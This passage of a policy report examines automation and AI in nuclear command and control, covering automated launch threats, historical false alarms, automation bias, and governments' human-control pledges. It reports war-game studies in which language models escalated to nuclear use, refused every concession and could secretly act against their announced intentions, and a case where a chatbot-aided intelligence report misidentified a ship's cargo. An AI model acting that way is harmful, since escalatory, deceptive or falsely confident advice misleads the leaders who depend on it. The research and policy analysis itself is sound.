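NATO could also respond in ways that the surveys didn't include. It could send troops and weapons to Estonia without using the missiles or strike aircraft that would trigger the computer. A human leader can punish an enemy for violating the spirit of a threat, but a machine with a fixed trigger will respond only to the actions that trigger covers. NATO governments could also make it harder for themselves to back down by publicly committing to defend Estonia whatever Russia did, which *Out of the Loop* suggests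 might blunt nuclear threats.

Still, all three studies give some support to the idea that automation could help a state coerce others. The evidence is strongest that the public finds automated threats more believable, since this result held in both public surveys. There is weaker evidence that governments would back down. The MPs already put the chance of nuclear use at nearly 40% with Putin in control, which suggests that a human threat can be quite believable and that automation may add less credibility than the theory assumes. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from the MPs' unchanged estimate that the incentives to automate are "somewhat limited".

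### Proving that nobody can stop the machine

A government that automates its nuclear launch does so by changing software, which its enemy can't see, whereas a driver who throws out the steering wheel gives up control in plain view. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes adversaries who watch and interpret each other's behaviour, each knowing that the other is doing the same, but automated launch gives them very little to watch.

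For the threat to work, the enemy would have to believe that the system exists, that it is switched on, and that nobody can override it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly, or tell other governments about it privately. A demonstration could show that the software can launch a missile, but not that the president cannot stop it. Letting the enemy inspect the code would reveal how to avoid or fool the trigger, and the owner could change the code afterwards. Announcements put a leader's reputation at stake, but a leader can make them without automating anything.

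Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, considers a similar problem with conventional weapons. The United States might replace its soldiers on the border between the two Koreas with robots programmed to strike North Korea if enough North Korean troops crossed. To convince South Korea that it would not call the robots off, the United States would have to program them to cut all contact with American commanders as soon as an attack was triggered. A software fault or a large military exercise could then start a war. South Korea is an ally, and the United States could show it far more about how the system works than Russia would show NATO about its own.

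Horowitz says that leaders are reluctant to give up control. An enemy that knows this will suspect a hidden override, which makes the claim that launch is automated even harder to believe.

The earlier example shows how much belief a state would need. Let *b* be the probability the target assigns to the system being real and impossible to stop. If it is real, it launches 90% of the time, and if it is a bluff, the leader launches 4% of the time, so:

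p = 0.9b + 0.04(1 − b)

With a threshold of 10%, the target should yield if it thinks the system is more than about 7% likely to be real. With a threshold of 50%, it would have to be about 53% sure. A doubtful claim might therefore persuade a government to abandon something it doesn't value highly, but not something it considers vital. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue that the claim only needs to be somewhat credible, and that a state might even leave its enemy unsure on purpose.

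If a weakly supported claim of automated launch is enough to coerce an enemy, a state can bluff. Unless a state can prove that it has automated its launch, it will look the same from outside as one that is pretending, and both will get the same concessions. Real automation also takes away the state's override and exposes it to the danger of an unwanted nuclear war. A calculating leader should therefore prefer to bluff, and enemies who understand this should discount such claims.

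This argument assumes that the state's enemies would not discover that the system was fake. In the surveys, intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, and a real agency might be able to tell an automated system from a fake one. A state that expected to be found out might therefore have a reason to build a real one. It would then be relying on foreign spies to establish that the system was real and to report this before their government decided to intervene.

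Coercion also requires an assurance that the target will be safe if it gives in, a point Leys takes from Schelling. This assurance conflicts with the need to prove that the threat is real. If leaders can't stop the system after activating it, the threat is more believable, but the promise to hold back is less believable because nobody could stop a mistaken launch. If leaders can switch the system off after a settlement, they can also switch it off when the target refuses to give in, which makes the threat less believable.

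### Uncrewed delivery vehicles

The experiments provide almost no evidence about weapons such as Poseidon. They varied who would decide to launch, and the threat referred to "at least one nuclear weapon" without specifying how it would travel.

Horowitz and colleagues also discuss automated launch separately from uncrewed bombers and torpedoes. They list automating launch, or threatening to, as something a state might do to gain a coercive advantage.

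A torpedo that nobody can recall commits its owner to the attack only after launch, when the target can no longer save itself by yielding. Leys describes a scenario with a comparable failure of conventional weapons, in which American submersibles that have lost contact with their commanders sink a Chinese cruiser during a ceasefire, and China breaks off the talks. If the owner can recall the torpedo, the attack again depends on a human decision, and the target may doubt that the human will go through with it.

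An uncrewed submarine could make an automated threat slightly more believable by removing the last chance for people to refuse a computer's launch order. An enemy might otherwise count on the crew refusing. A weapon waiting on the seabed could even carry its own trigger and attack when it detected enemy warships. In both cases, the added pressure on the enemy would come from automating the decision to attack.

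## How much the person in the loop decides

Even if only a person may order a nuclear launch, that person may decide very little. A president with a few minutes to decide, who sees only what the warning system shows and whose advisers see the same screens, may add little to the computer's assessment. Requiring a person's approval improves the outcome only if that person is more likely to refuse when the machine is wrong than when it is right.

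### The minutes available

The table shows a Russian missile attack on American silos. Most of the times come from estimates in earlier sections, and the one minute for satellite detection is an assumption.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles leave Russia |
| 1 | Satellites detect their exhaust |
| 4 | The warning team in Colorado finishes its assessment |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
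| 23 | Last moment to order a launch, if American missiles need seven minutes to get clear |
| 30 | Warheads arrive |

The president nominally has 19 minutes after the first assessment, but officers need some of that time to reach the president, set up the conference call and explain the options. A president who also waits for radar data may have only eight minutes left when it arrives. This is consistent with the outside estimates of under ten minutes.

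A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about 12 minutes. A president would have to order any launch by minute five, one minute after the team in Colorado had finished. In that minute the president could do little except accept or reject what the officers recommended.

### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. A siren went off and a large red screen showed the word "launch". The computer reported that the United States had fired an intercontinental missile, and gave the report its highest reliability rating. It then reported four more missiles, and the message changed to "missile strike".

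Petrov said in interviews years later that he doubted the alert because he thought the Americans would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed almost 30 levels of checks so cleanly. A separate group of operators watching for missiles saw none. But they were only a support service, and Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the protocol required him to go by the computer.

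He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He thought he had about an even chance of being right, and he was certain only after some 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. Investigators later found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) observes that people who call for a human in the loop presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. But Petrov got the right answer by departing from his instructions. According to Hoffman, the journalist who wrote about Perimeter, Petrov normally worked on the early-warning system's algorithms and took only occasional shifts in the bunker. Petrov said that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey, and that the Soviet Union was lucky to have him on duty that night.

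Petrov had no power to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide what to do, and if Podvig is right that Moscow mainly planned to absorb a first strike, they might have waited. It is not certain that he prevented a nuclear war, but he did keep a false report from reaching frightened leaders as a real one. Relations with Washington were terrible at the time, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

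In 1983, Stanislav Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve more than five missiles. The same reasoning would not have exposed a false alarm in Colorado four years earlier. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning computers, and the displays showed a massive Soviet attack, which was what officers expected a real one to look like. They discovered the mistake by checking directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

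### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people with the authority to overrule a machine trusted it instead. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and recommends which to shoot down. On 23 March, a British Tornado jet was returning to base when a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the jet.

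A British inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had little outside information. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

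Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, an American pilot flying a Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, but they were set to fire automatically, so the missiles launched without an order to fire.

The Patriot crews had a much stronger personal reason than Petrov to act on the warning. A crew that held its fire against a real anti-radiation missile might have been dead within a minute, whereas Petrov's report could not have stopped a missile aimed at him. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the crews were simply less careful than he was.

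The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that very few of the objects in the sky were hostile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. When friendly objects outnumber hostile ones by thousands to one, a system with even a very low error rate will eventually kill friendly crews.

### How often an alarm would be right

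Nuclear attacks are much rarer still, so a warning system can be very accurate and yet raise alarms that are almost always false. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack is under way in a given period. The system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of periods without one. In ten million such periods there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore:

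99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

An officer who knows that the system gives a false alarm in only one of every thousand quiet periods may think that an alarm is 99.9% certain to be real. That confuses the share of quiet periods that produce an alarm with the share of alarms that are false.

More evidence changes the answer a great deal. The table uses the same numbers except where noted, and the second sensor is as accurate as the first.

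| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% |
| One alarm, while an independent second sensor detects nothing | 0.01% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 91% |
| Alarms from two sensors, when half of the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 2% |
| One alarm during a crisis, when the chance of attack beforehand was 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

Two alarms are much stronger evidence of an attack than one only if the sensors fail for different reasons. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared satellite but not a ground radar. Two satellites of the same design looking at the same clouds might both raise a false alarm. In the example, a second alarm of that kind raises the probability that the attack is real only from 1% to 2%.

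Political context affects the starting estimate. An alarm in a quiet month is almost certainly false, but the same alarm during a war between nuclear powers might be real. Crises are therefore dangerous even when the equipment works as well as usual. In the simple model used earlier for Perimeter, leaders who had only a 10% chance of retaliating if they waited should launch when they were more than 53% sure of an attack. A single alarm in a crisis brings their confidence close to that threshold.

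Context can also suggest that an alarm is false. If real attacks would almost never begin with five missiles, but faulty sensors often report a handful, a report of five missiles is evidence of a fault. Designers could program a computer to make this inference, but the designers of Petrov's system apparently did not.

### Experiments on trusting machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor a simulated aircraft cockpit, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, they followed it about 65% of the time, although their fully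 reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could revise their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI system. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If officers respond the same way, a short introduction to AI could increase their trust in it.

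In two other experiments, published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues had more than 500 people look at briefly displayed images and decide whether to fire on a target. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians killed in drone strikes. After participants made a decision, a robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

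None of these participants was a trained officer deciding about nuclear weapons. Training could reduce the bias, and so might the higher stakes, since people often become more cautious about algorithms when more depends on the answer. But the Patriot crews were trained and faced high stakes. Kahn and two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, argued in 2024 that an organisation's rules matter as well as its people. They contrasted the Army's heavily automated use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of the ship-based Aegis system, which involves more human control.

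More human control does not always help, because a person who can overrule a machine may overrule it when it is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack.

### AI in early warning

The best argument for using AI in nuclear warning is that it could reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes how other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or look for odd readings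 that suggest a broken sensor.

These tasks suit machine learning better than predicting a surprise attack does. Countries test missiles often, so engineers have real launches to learn from. But Agahi warns that deciding whether a launch is an attack depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack.

In the earlier example, cutting false alarms tenfold would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 1% to 9% and leave a tenth as many occasions for a fatal mistake. But most alarms would still be false, and officers who rarely saw the system make an error might question it less readily. Faster analysis could also save most of the Colorado team's three minutes. The president would benefit only if the officers used those minutes to gather more evidence rather than to ask for an answer sooner.

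In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, announced plans to combine data from satellites, radars and other sources to find connections that analysts might miss. Combining sources should usually improve accuracy. But if one program turns all the data into a single assessment, a fault in that program could make the satellites and radars appear to agree, leaving the officer with one alarm that looks like two independent ones.

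General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI, under human authority, to speed up human decisions. Peters (2026) takes a similar position in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He argues that reducing the human role in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good, but that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how conflicts escalate.

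Nuclear uses of AI do not seem to be the Pentagon's main concern. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published in June, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 article on the opportunities and risks of AI in nuclear command. They judge that nuclear uses are now "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3. They also see modest progress on human control, because China has joined the United States in endorsing it, a step they called for in 2024.

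### False intelligence during the Iran war

AI can also influence nuclear decisions through ordinary intelligence, as NTI noted when it called for fail-safe reviews. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in what they know.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes such a case. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's account, quoted in *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (Slashdot, 2026), armed Americans were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at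 the report. An analyst at a special operations command had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

In the opinion of one anonymous CNN source, the report "almost started a war", but a boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest. Still, several people handled the report before anyone checked how the analyst had reached its conclusion. Keating notes that the public account does not explain how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad analysts have always hidden their uncertainty, but "with AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment."

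The officials caught the error because they had time to investigate the report before the boarding began. With a missile warning, they would have had only minutes, and the aircraft in the air might have been bombers.

Commanders know about the problem. In June 2026, before CNN published its story, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said troops had to be "very careful" about using AI in lethal operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026). But in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to speed up the military's adoption of AI and remove bureaucratic barriers.

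American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war with the help of Maven, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had probably chosen some targets long before. But former officials told O'Connor that people may be unable to keep up with such systems.

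One of the first day's strikes hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Agahi uses it as an example of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, however, cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data. On that account, a person had apparently recorded the crucial information, but it never reached the people who needed it. The strike is therefore good evidence that formal human approval is worth little when the approver lacks the right information, but it only weakly supports the claim that officers deferred to a machine's judgement.

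### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If staff officers ask language models for advice in a crisis, the models' own tendencies could influence which options reach a president. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

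At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which the simulation raised to the maximum through a feature that imitated accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Open-ended games alone would have made it look much more restrained than it was under pressure, and nuclear decisions usually involve pressure. But each deadline came with its own scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

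The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that escalated more on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some players were told in their instructions that they were risk-takers or that their opportunity might not come again. A model that refused to make concessions may therefore have been responding correctly to the game. No humans played the same games, so the results can't show whether people would have behaved better.

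*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler format with far more data. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. Eight models answered each multiple-choice question about these scenarios five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, making up 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

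The results were also unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An officer who asked once and got a nuclear threat might have got a conventional response by asking again. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

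Part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about how readily models use nuclear weapons arises because each game contains many decisions. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns and two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one nuclear use. The remaining difference probably comes from the rules, the scenarios and the way each move provokes the next.

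These studies can show that a model's advice changes with the deadline, the country and chance, and that a model that looks cautious in one test may not be in another, but they cannot show what a president would do with the advice. Real systems would have different instructions and access to secret data, and newer models have already replaced the ones tested. The multiple-choice format also left out options that matter in a real crisis, such as asking for more information or contacting the enemy privately.

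The results make Peters's proposal look more useful in peacetime than in an emergency. In peacetime, analysts could run a scenario hundreds of times, study the range of answers and look for dangers they had missed, but a staff officer with ten minutes in an emergency might ask once and treat the answer as advice.

### Conditions for a real decision

A person needs enough time to decide after independent evidence arrives, not just after the first alarm. A state can most reliably provide that time by dropping the requirement to launch before the enemy's warheads land, which is easiest if its submarines would survive an attack. A slow torpedo doesn't need to be launched quickly either, if the submarine carrying it survives.

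Independent information has to reach the person without passing through the software that raised the alarm. The person could get it by calling a radar station directly or by using a hotline to the other government. Two analysts who consult the same chatbot are not independent sources.

The person also has to understand how the system fails. Knowing which weather, software updates or kinds of missile test have caused false alarms before is much more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. Exercises could measure this understanding by mixing realistic false alarms with realistic attacks. If officers accepted 95% of the real warnings and 90% of the false ones, their review would remove only one false alarm in ten. If they instead accepted only 10% of the false ones, it would remove nine in ten and still lose only 5% of the real warnings. No public figures of this kind seem to exist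 for nuclear warning crews.

Finally, the person must be free to refuse, and the refusal must have an effect. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm, and gave him no reward. If an American missile crew refuses, the launch can still go ahead. A president is completely free by law to refuse, but may be looking at a book of prepared strikes while officers count down the minutes. Waiting would be easier to choose if the book included it as a plan like the others, listing the evidence due in the next ten minutes and the forces that could still retaliate afterwards.

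## What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. None has put its promise into a treaty. Most of the promises concern the decision to use nuclear weapons and do not mention what happens to a weapon after launch.

### American policy and law

American administrations usually set out their nuclear policy in a Nuclear Posture Review. In the October 2022 review, the Biden administration promised to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". This covers much more than the launch decision, because "informing" the president includes warning and intelligence, and "executing" includes at least the steps between the order and the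 release of the weapon. The government decides which actions are "critical" and has not published a list.

A posture review does not bind the next president, but the Trump administration kept the policy. In a report for the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), quoted by the Arms Control Association, the administration promised that "in all cases" a human would stay "in the loop", both in informing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use and in carrying them out. "In all cases" rules out exceptions, so the new wording is stricter in that respect, but it omits the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". Read literally, the 2022 promise required a person at every critical action, while a single person somewhere in the process might satisfy the 2026 one. The drafters may have just wanted a shorter sentence, and there is no public sign that procedures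 changed.

Congress put a related principle into law in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. The section makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A "positive" action means that somebody has to do something, such as turn a key. A supervisor who is only "on the loop" when the order is carried out, able to press a stop button but not required to act, would not meet that standard.

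Section 1638 is still a statement of policy that uses "should" rather than "shall" and sets no penalty for ignoring it. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it before the session ended. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 list of commitments includes no later defence act that replaces section 1638.

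### Shared statements

The American wording of October 2022 closely followed a joint working paper that Britain, France and the United States submitted to the NPT review conference that August. In it, they said they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on nuclear use. Governments submit working papers for discussion, and other members need not accept them. France referred to the commitment again in its report to the 2026 conference. Britain had also promised on its own, in its June 2022 strategy for AI in defence, that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times".

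In February 2023 the United States proposed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that included almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out. More than 40 countries joined the United States in endorsing that version in November, according to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. The "Blueprint for Action", the outcome of a September 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, restored the sentence. Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not.

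In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, said Washington had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control of nuclear weapons and wanted China and Russia to do the same, as Thubron reported in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, describe this as an echo of the 2022 paper. The resemblance is limited, because the affirmation leaves out the paper's references to informing and executing the decision. The leaders signed nothing, and the wording comes from official accounts of their conversation.

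Neither government is known to have withdrawn the Lima statement. The Trump administration's 2026 report addresses the same subject for American forces, but it is a national policy, not an understanding with Beijing. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called it essential that humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control", but it did not define "relevant".

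### Russia, India, Pakistan and the two silent states

In January 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia had still made no pledge of this kind. Russia came closer in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, where it said that human judgement has a "decisive role" in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. Russia was describing what it says it does now and made no commitment about the future. The phrase "decisive role" also allows machines to have other roles.

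In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint". But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

Indian Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan told the UN that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged every nuclear-weapon state to endorse the principle. Pakistan presumably means to follow the principle itself, but it did not describe its own procedures.

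Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and any promise about how it controls them would amount to admitting it has them, so its silence is little evidence of whether it wants to automate anything. North Korea has no such reason for silence. Its 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system, but it also reserves every nuclear decision for Kim Jong Un, which is a form of human control.

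### The UN resolution of December 2025

Mexico tried to turn these separate statements into a general rule through a General Assembly resolution that it drafted and introduced with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command.

In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), members demanded that until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for those weapons, whether or not the systems use AI. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they apply those policies. The Assembly can only recommend these measures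 to states, not require them. Mexico told delegates that the resolution created no new process and would cost nothing.

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly later adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The eight opponents in the committee were Argentina, Burundi, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the committee. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against. China must therefore have abstained, and apparently India and Pakistan did too.

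Britain and France voted against a resolution that took note of their own promise, and the United States voted against one that took note of its statement with China. The Assembly credited the wording of the 2022 paper only to Britain and France, although the United States had co-written the paper. The omission may reflect doubt in late 2025 about whether the Trump administration still supported the paper, which it did not reaffirm until May 2026.

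Russia explained its vote the day before. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the initiative "clearly premature" because countries had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. He also argued that such talks should be held mainly among nuclear-armed states and should not separate AI from wider questions of strategic stability. The terms do lack agreed definitions, but Russia uses "human control" in its own statements, and governments often adopt a general principle before defining its terms.

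France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given jointly with Britain and the United States, calls the NPT the foundation for achieving a world without nuclear weapons. This fits the three states' habit of making promises about human control at NPT conferences and in their own words. The American vote also fits a broader dislike of international rules on AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection that a separate resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime". That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations does not list Britain, France or China among the opponents or the abstainers. Britain, France and China therefore seem to object less to UN discussion of military AI than to the Assembly making demands about their nuclear forces.

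Some states without nuclear weapons had doubts too. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and benefits of AI. Switzerland voted in favour, but its delegate said the text did not deal with what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Switzerland also abstained on a paragraph about AI's technical failings because it thought the paragraph confused ordinary digital risks, such as intrusion, with risks particular to AI. That paragraph passed the Assembly by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Egypt, by contrast, regretted that Mexico had weakened the draft to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back".

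The resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, despite eight objections. It is unclear whether a successor passed. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the 2025 resolution a "cautious move toward risk reduction", limited by rivalry between the nuclear powers and their uneven commitments. That description is fair, since no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution.

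### The commitments compared

For each commitment, the table shows who has made it, which stages of an attack it covers, whether it is legally binding, whether outsiders could check it, and what a government would have to do to drop it.

| Commitment | Who has made it | Stages | Legal force | Outside check | To drop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 and 2026 | United States | Warning to release, and ending nuclear use | None | None | Issue a new policy |
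| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | United States | Carrying out the president's order | A law, but without penalties | Congress can ask questions | Pass another law |
| Joint NPT paper, 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Warning to release | None | None | Issue a new national policy |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Endorsing states, including Pakistan | Warning to release | None | None | Withdraw or ignore it |
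| British AI strategy, 2022 | Britain | All, if read literally | None | None | Publish a new strategy |
| US-China statement, 2024 | China, United States | Decision | None | None | Stop repeating it |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | China | All, for "relevant" weapons | None | None | Publish a new white paper |
| Russian NPT report, 2026 | Russia | Unspecified | None | None | Nothing, as it makes no promise |
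| Indian statement, 2026 | India | Any "decisions" | None | None | Make a new statement |
| Pakistani submission to the UN | Pakistan, in principle | Decision | None | None | Make a new statement |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | No nuclear-armed state | The command system | A recommendation | Voluntary reports | Nothing, as none accepted it |

The American statute is the only one of these commitments that is law, and it is the hardest to drop because a president cannot repeal it alone. It would still be hard to enforce in court. A president who wanted to automate part of the launch process could argue that the new system did not "compromise" the principle, and much of the evidence would be secret.

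The governments' statements are weakest on outside checks. They do not provide for inspections, exchanges of data or even a common format for reports. A foreign inspector who saw a key switch in a missile control centre could not tell whether a program could also send the launch signal.

### Whether any promise covers a weapon after launch

Suppose Russia's president orders the launch of a Poseidon at an enemy port, and nobody can communicate with the torpedo for the next two days. Under the wording of the US-China statement, humans were in control because a person decided to use the weapon. The same is true under Pakistan's wording, and under India's unless software changed the target on the way, which might count as a "decision regarding nuclear weapons". Russia could also truthfully say that human judgement had been decisive, since people chose the target and ordered the launch. It can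 therefore field Poseidon without contradicting its 2026 report.

The 2022 joint paper is harder to interpret because it also covers "executing" the decision. If execution ends when the weapon leaves its platform, a torpedo that cannot be contacted after launch complies. If it ends when the warhead explodes, the torpedo does not comply, but neither does any ballistic missile on a British, French or American submarine. The three governments presumably meant the steps up to release, since they cannot have meant to rule out their own missiles.

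Unlike the others, the American promise covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use. If a president agreed to a ceasefire while an American torpedo like Poseidon was on its way, nobody could fully carry out that decision. This is the best textual argument that a slow weapon that cannot be recalled would violate a national pledge. But the United States also keeps ICBMs that it cannot recall, so "terminate" probably means that a person must send the order to stop firing. The promise also applies only to American weapons, and Poseidon is Russian.

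Britain's promise of political control "at all times" would cover a weapon in transit if taken literally, but no one can control British missiles once they have left the submarine. China's phrase about "all relevant weapons systems" has the same difficulty. Russia's 2024 comments come closest to covering a weapon in transit, because they refer to human control over the "operation" of weapons. But they concern weapons that use AI, and a torpedo that follows a preset route using if-then rules may not use AI.

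The UN resolution applies whether or not a system uses AI, but it covers command, control and communications, not the weapons. It would require human oversight of a radio link for recalling Poseidon if Russia built one, but it does not require Russia to build one.

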